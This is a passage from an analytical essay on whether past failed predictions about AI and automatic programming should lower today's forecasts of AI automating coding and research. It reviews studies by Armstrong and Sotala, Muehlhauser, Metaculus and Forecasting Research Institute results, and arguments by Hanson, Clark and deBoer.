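The history of automatic programming gives a reason to doubt forecasts that AI will choose and judge research, but it provides very little data. Every earlier wave left people to decide what the program should do, and deciding what to investigate is at least as hard. However, none of those waves included a failed attempt to automate AI research. A forecaster could treat the software record as one reference class among several and give it perhaps a quarter of the weight. Suppose the direct evidence suggests a 40% chance that AI will take over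 these research decisions by some date, and the software record, if it applied fully, would lower that to 28%. Giving the record a quarter of the weight would lower the forecast to 37% instead.

Even those 3 points may be too many for a forecaster who has already accounted for Kirgis and colleagues' results. The old systems needed people to decide what was worth building, and the 2026 agents failed because they could not tell what was worth pursuing. If the forecaster lowers the estimate for the agents' poor judgment, and again because earlier machines lacked judgment too, much of the second reduction repeats the first.

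The direct evidence should also be discounted, but for a different reason. Most of it comes from companies that sell the models and benefit from seeming close to automated research. They would probably publish rising figures for code written and tasks completed whether or not their systems were about to make research decisions, so these figures are weak evidence that the systems are. The same companies' less flattering findings, such as how often people had to step in, are easier to believe. More trials like Kirgis and colleagues', with newer models and many more than two questions, would improve a careful forecast more than another year of company figures of either kind.

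## How recent forecasts have fared, and what forecasters conclude from the older failures

Most of the predictions counted so far were about software, but other researchers have collected predictions about AI in general and tried to work out whether the people who make them are good at forecasting. The older predictions were mostly too optimistic. Since 2019, forecasters have also made predictions about AI progress with specific numbers and dates, which other people have checked. Many of these newer forecasts proved too cautious.

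### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 95 predictions of when a machine would match human thinking, which two researchers had found by searching literature published since 1950. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year so that they could be compared. He used the midpoint when someone gave a range, the stated year when someone named a year by which the chance was 50%, and the median member's date when a source reported the views of a group.

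The experts' dates often differed by fifty years, but predictions that put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away were especially common. They made up 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). Muehlhauser traced I. J. Good's guesses, which all fall in this range. In 1959 Good expected a really useful artificial brain in about 20 years, in 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994.

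A cynical explanation for twenty-year forecasts is that the date is close enough to make a researcher's work sound important, but so distant that nobody will check the prediction during the researcher's career. Another popular theory is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala tested this theory on 55 predictions and rejected it, because only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

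Armstrong and Sotala then looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed. The spread of times between prediction and predicted arrival was much the same as for the expert and non-expert predictions, so they thought recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. They also expected poor results on theoretical grounds, because research on expertise suggests that experts judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts the arrival of human-level AI gets no such feedback.

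They concluded that people should be much less certain about any date for AI, which is different from expecting AI later. By this reasoning, someone whose best guess is 2035, and who thinks 2028 very unlikely, should consider both 2028 and 2070 more plausible than before. Their results therefore support discounting confident forecasts, including confident forecasts that nothing much will happen.

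### Failed predictions and the survey of 1972

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a flaw in Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed predictions with the full set. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, thirty people predict when human-level AI will arrive. Each time, ten say in 10 years, ten say in 20 and ten say in 30. By 2011, sixty of the ninety predictions have failed. Thirty of these gave 10 years, twenty gave 20 and ten gave 30, because fewer of the longer predictions have come due. The failed predictions are therefore shorter on average than the full set, even though people predicted the same way each time. If the two sets look alike, as Armstrong and Sotala found, the way people predict probably did change.

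AI Impacts found that predictions from before and after 2000 had very similar spreads, which counts somewhat against the recent ones, since the earlier methods had not worked. But the earliest public forecasters do seem to have been more optimistic than later ones. In AI Impacts' version of the dataset, all six public predictions from before 1980 put AI closer than the median for the whole set, 30 years. If early and late forecasters thought alike, the chance of this would be under 2%, the same as getting six heads in a row.

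A forecaster can reasonably predict, decade after decade, that AI is the same number of years away. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year, and who does not revise that figure, will always put the median 20 years away. According to Davidson's model, decades of failure should lower a small yearly chance only slightly, so a careful forecaster who did revise the figure would also keep moving the date back.

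Another weakness of the dataset is that Armstrong's rule for groups reduced a whole survey to one prediction. The AI researcher Donald Michie ran this survey in 1972, and 42% of the computer scientists in it put human-level machines over fifty years away. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, counts 63 respondents and only eleven other predictions from before 1980, so the survey would supply 85% of the early predictions if each respondent counted separately. AI Impacts later removed survey results that the compilers had entered as single predictions, according to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*.

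The respondents' median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. Grace thinks this shows that AI researchers moved to something like modern views soon after the field began. But the survey offered only about five answers, none between twenty and fifty years, so someone who expected AI in 35 years may have chosen fifty.

When Grace was writing in 2015, only about a quarter of the respondents had turned out to be wrong. The fifty years ended in 2022 without a human-level machine, so roughly three-fifths have now proved too optimistic. Their forecasts were still much more cautious than the famous quotations from their time. A forecaster who estimates past over-optimism from those quotations will therefore discount ordinary researchers' views too heavily.

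### What Muehlhauser did and did not conclude

Muehlhauser asked whether people should adjust their views of AI today to correct for errors in earlier predictions. He traced the original forecasts and read or skimmed several histories of the field. He concluded that the hype was real, though later exaggerated, and that it peaked between 1956 and 1973.

He also found that AI researchers had noticed their mistake. After about 1973, few experts spoke of expecting human-level AI within decades. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in a narrow field. The term "AI winter", for a collapse in funding and interest, came from AI researchers who warned in 1984, near the height of that boom, that expectations were too high.

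If today's researchers learned caution from past failures, their forecasts already include some correction, and a forecaster who discounts them further may count the same failures twice. The risk is smaller with forecasts from company executives who never belonged to that research culture or who have products to sell.

Muehlhauser also tried to guess whether the early optimists would have persuaded him. He thought they might well have if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to people like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he thought he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He admits that hindsight makes this guess unreliable, but there were good arguments for caution at the time. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised the methods then in use. Muehlhauser had expected the critique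 to be weak, but judged it largely correct for roughly the right reasons.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, reached a similar view of Dreyfus. They wrote that, by every reasonable test of the time, the scientists who planned the 1956 Dartmouth conference should have been more reliable than Dreyfus, a philosopher outside the field, but the scientists were badly wrong and he was right. Studying what the programs could do, and why they failed on harder problems, would have been a better guide than the two sides' credentials.

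Muehlhauser's study supports taking past hype into account, but he never says how much to adjust today's forecasts. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from the collected predictions, because 46 of the 65 he classified came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists who knew each other in the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Forecasts that other people have checked

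In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many users. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) checked where each answer fell in the range the site had predicted. Unbiased forecasts should be too high about as often as too low.

Over all the questions together, he found no bias. The separate categories looked different:

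- Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks.
- They overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of AI papers.
- They slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but by too little to rule out chance.

Prieto observes that this is consistent with AI improving quickly on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but he also gives reasons to doubt that reading. Some of the questions on computing power were about supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations, the number of papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines, and the economic questions were far from measuring whether AI helps anyone do their work. The results are therefore good evidence about benchmarks but weak evidence about practical effects.

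In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts from 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Both groups also underestimated AI progress, on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

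A later forecast concerned the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competition programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert on its panel expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

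The difference is less dramatic than it sounds, because the hard set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment below the post. A score of 33% means five solved problems, and 14% means about two. When the institute asked its question, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved two more than those models combined. The experts' forecast was still too low, but the size of their error depends on very few problems.

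In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizon at 80% success. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added an Anthropic model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the 80% horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then, as the 50% horizon reportedly has, it will reach about 14 hours by the end of December. This is only an extrapolation, but the median expert's forecast would be too low even if the horizon grew much more slowly.

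| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, benchmark scores | Various | Mostly higher | Too cautious |
| Metaculus, computing power and papers | Various | Mostly lower | Too optimistic |
| Olympiad gold standard | 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 | Too cautious |
| Hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems, 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too cautious |
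| Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by early May | Not yet due, probably too cautious |
| Time saved in METR's first developer trial | 38% to 39% (outside experts) | 19% more time | Too optimistic |
| Amodei on AI writing 90% of code | By September 2025 | Not across the industry | Too optimistic |

### Whether the pattern is real

The table fits the idea that people underestimate AI's benchmark scores and overestimate its practical effects, but different people made the two kinds of forecast. The institute's panel made most of the underestimates, while the overestimates of practical effects came from an AI executive and from specialists whom METR had asked about one trial. The pattern may only show that superforecasters are more cautious than executives, whatever they are forecasting. A proper test would have the same people forecast both benchmarks and practical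 effects. Metaculus users came closest to doing this, but their non-benchmark questions had little to do with usefulness.

Lists of bold forecasts have the opposite problem. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction of an olympiad gold came true. The four failures included Amodei's prediction and the claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. The one-in-five success rate deserves caution because the site has no named author and chose the predictions for being loud. Superforecasters had also thought the olympiad gold almost impossible, so ignoring the enthusiasts on that question would have been a mistake.

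The benchmark forecasts that were too cautious are also less independent than they look. Models improved faster than people expected between 2022 and 2026, which affected every benchmark at about the same time, so these errors should count as little more than one. If progress slowed, the same forecasters might overestimate it.

Even one such surprise is more relevant to the task claim than the errors of the 1960s. It concerns current technology, and the forecasts had exact definitions and checkable outcomes. Recent evidence suggests that a forecaster who lowers predictions of coding scores because Simon was too optimistic is correcting in the wrong direction. The surprise supports the replacement claim much less, because a high score on 15 competition problems does not show whether a company can manage without the person who notices a missing invoice.

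The panel's forecasts about employment will take longer to check. People with at most a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at the 15 largest technology companies when the institute asked in late 2025, down from 15% in 2023. The median expert expects little change by 2040, with a share of 7.8%. Some panellists blamed AI for the low figure, and others blamed the economy.

### Dates for automated coding and for AGI

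The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known dates for automated coding. Early in 2026, its median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). Another of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The group reports in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) that its dates have since moved slightly earlier.

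AI Productivity describes this as a forecast of when AI replaces coders, but the group predicts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. If the engineers alone could produce 100 units of software and the AI alone could produce 120, the company would keep the AI if it had to choose. But if the two together produce 250, it has a good reason to keep both. The forecast could therefore come true on time without any engineer losing their job.

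The group's original model used METR's time horizons to predict when this system would arrive. In such a model, the failures of earlier decades can matter only through the forecasters' judgment of how far to trust the trend. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by grind, in which more money and work bring steady improvement, from progress that needs a new idea. They warn that people can predict the first fairly well, but a forecast based on it must also show that no new idea is necessary. Longer time horizons on automatically scored tasks may come from grind, but it is less clear whether agents will learn through grind to notice what a client forgot to mention.

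The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives much later dates, but for a much harder target. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the person's cost. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' figures therefore imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, half of the 80%.

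The gap between 2028 and 2050 is not evidence that the panel discounted its forecasts for past hype, because a system could write all of a company's code and still fail the panel's test by being poor at law or accountancy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, do report that the panel's forecasts fall far short of AI executives' warnings about imminent superintelligence. But a panellist who doubts the executives may be thinking of old failures, present weaknesses or the cost of electricity, and the size of the disagreement doesn't show which. The researchers also analysed 1.7 million words of the panellists' written reasons to find out why some expected fast progress and others slow.

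In its summaries of the 2025 and 2026 surveys, the institute cites recent forecasts that were too low as evidence that its experts still underestimate benchmark progress. It does not mention failed predictions from the 1960s or 1980s, or tell readers to lower the panel's forecasts because of them.

The panel's dates also fall within the range that forecasters favoured in Armstrong and Sotala's collection, 16 to 25 years ahead. In 2026, the panel's medians of 2050 and 2047 are 24 and 21 years away. This may be a coincidence, or it may follow from a sensible model in which AI has a small chance of arriving each year. But a sceptic who distrusts forecasts that are always twenty years away has at least as much reason to distrust the panel's dates as the AI Futures Project's date, which can be tested soon.

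A much larger survey, which Korzekwa of AI Impacts co-wrote, shows how strongly the wording of a question can affect the answer. In October 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about full automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second should take 69 years longer. A forecaster can make the same researchers seem excited or calm by quoting only one of the two answers.

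The forecast date for tasks was also 13 years earlier than in a survey taken the year before. The old failures were the same in both years, so they cannot explain the change. New systems such as ChatGPT are a likelier cause, though the later survey also had far more respondents.

### Hanson's test by software spending

Robin Hanson, who argued in "This Time Isn't Different" that every automation boom seems special to those living through it, has since proposed a test of whether AI is making software much cheaper. In *When AI Day of Reckoning?*, an April 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he reasons that companies want many software projects they cannot afford, so if AI makes software much cheaper, they should commission far more of it and total spending should rise. If spending does not grow faster within a few years, AI has not cut costs nearly as much as its supporters hope.

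He allows about three years for results to appear after most people agree that AI makes software much cheaper. A typical project takes six to nine months, and organisations may need one to three years to change how they work. If people agreed in 2023, the results should already be visible, but if they agreed only in 2025, the results should appear around 2028.

Readers of Overcoming Bias argued about when the three years began. One dated the decisive improvement to December 2025, which would make the test due at the end of 2028. Another replied that people had used AI effectively for coding for years and that only awareness of it had changed. Hanson answered that he had made his claims conditional because he did not know when the consensus had formed. His answer is honest, but it lets each side move the deadline by choosing a different starting date.

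The test has a further problem, which a little economics makes clear. Hanson writes that if the cost of software halved, total spending should more than double. That requires demand to respond very strongly. Economists measure the response by the elasticity of demand, *e*, which is roughly the percentage rise in purchases for each 1% fall in price. If *e* is constant, halving the price multiplies total spending by

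2^(*e* − 1)

If the price halves and elasticity is 1, spending does not change, because companies buy twice as much. Spending rises by 41% if elasticity is 1.5, and more than doubles only if it is above 2. Disappointing growth in spending could therefore mean that AI had failed to cut costs, or that it had cut them and companies wanted only moderately more software. The measurements of app stores, where new apps multiplied but attracted little use, make the second explanation plausible in at least part of the market.

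Hanson explicitly argues from past hype that new technologies that attract this much excitement usually disappoint, though he gives no figure. Even so, after a long conversation with the programmer Bram Cohen, he thought it about as likely as not that AI would help software spending grow two- to threefold over the next decade and would take 10% to 20% of the revenue.

If that happened, spending on everything other than AI would be between 1.6 and 2.7 times what it is now. Some of it would go to marketing and equipment, but plenty would be left to pay people. Hanson's forecast is therefore consistent with AI becoming a huge business in software while programmers keep their jobs. When exact measures were requested in the discussion on his blog, the suggestions were total software spending or employment. Spending could double while employment fell, so only employment tests the replacement claim.

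### Two ways to use the past

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, draws a more hopeful lesson from earlier mistakes. In *The AI revolution is here. Will the economy survive the transition?*, a discussion with Burry and others published in January 2026, Clark recalls that most experts in 2017 expected general-purpose AI to come from agents that started with no knowledge and learned through a series of increasingly hard tasks. These agents became better than any human at the games they practised, but never became generally capable. Training large models on huge amounts of existing data succeeded instead, an approach only a few people had bet on.

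Progress can be rapid even when most experts are wrong about the method, because somebody else can find a better one. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the failure of the 1980s logic machines shows that automatic programming is impossible. But the same history should make forecasters less sure of today's method. If most experts misjudged the best method in 2017, they could also be wrong to expect that larger models and more training will be enough to give coding agents research judgment.

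Clark also says that Anthropic often tells policymakers that current AI is the worst it will ever be. This is hard to dispute, since nobody has to go back to an older model, but it does not indicate how fast models will improve. A programmer's job could be safe for decades even if models improve every year.

The writer Freddie deBoer uses the record in the opposite way. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects* (February 2026), he compared predictions about AI with the wild promises that respected scientists had made for the Human Genome Project. He called today's predictions "very unlikely to come true" and said he would take extreme claims seriously only when someone could show him the effects now. He does not say how much of his doubt comes from the earlier failures, so we cannot attribute a particular discount to him.

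His rule helps people decide whether to buy a product today without paying for promises, but it works less well for forecasting. In early 2025, nobody could have shown him a gold-medal result at the mathematics olympiad, yet one arrived that July. Calling a prediction very unlikely is also a claim about the future, so his rule would require him to set that aside too. He seems to accept this in practice, because he offered a bet on AI's effects over the next three years, and nobody can choose fair terms without estimating how likely those effects are.
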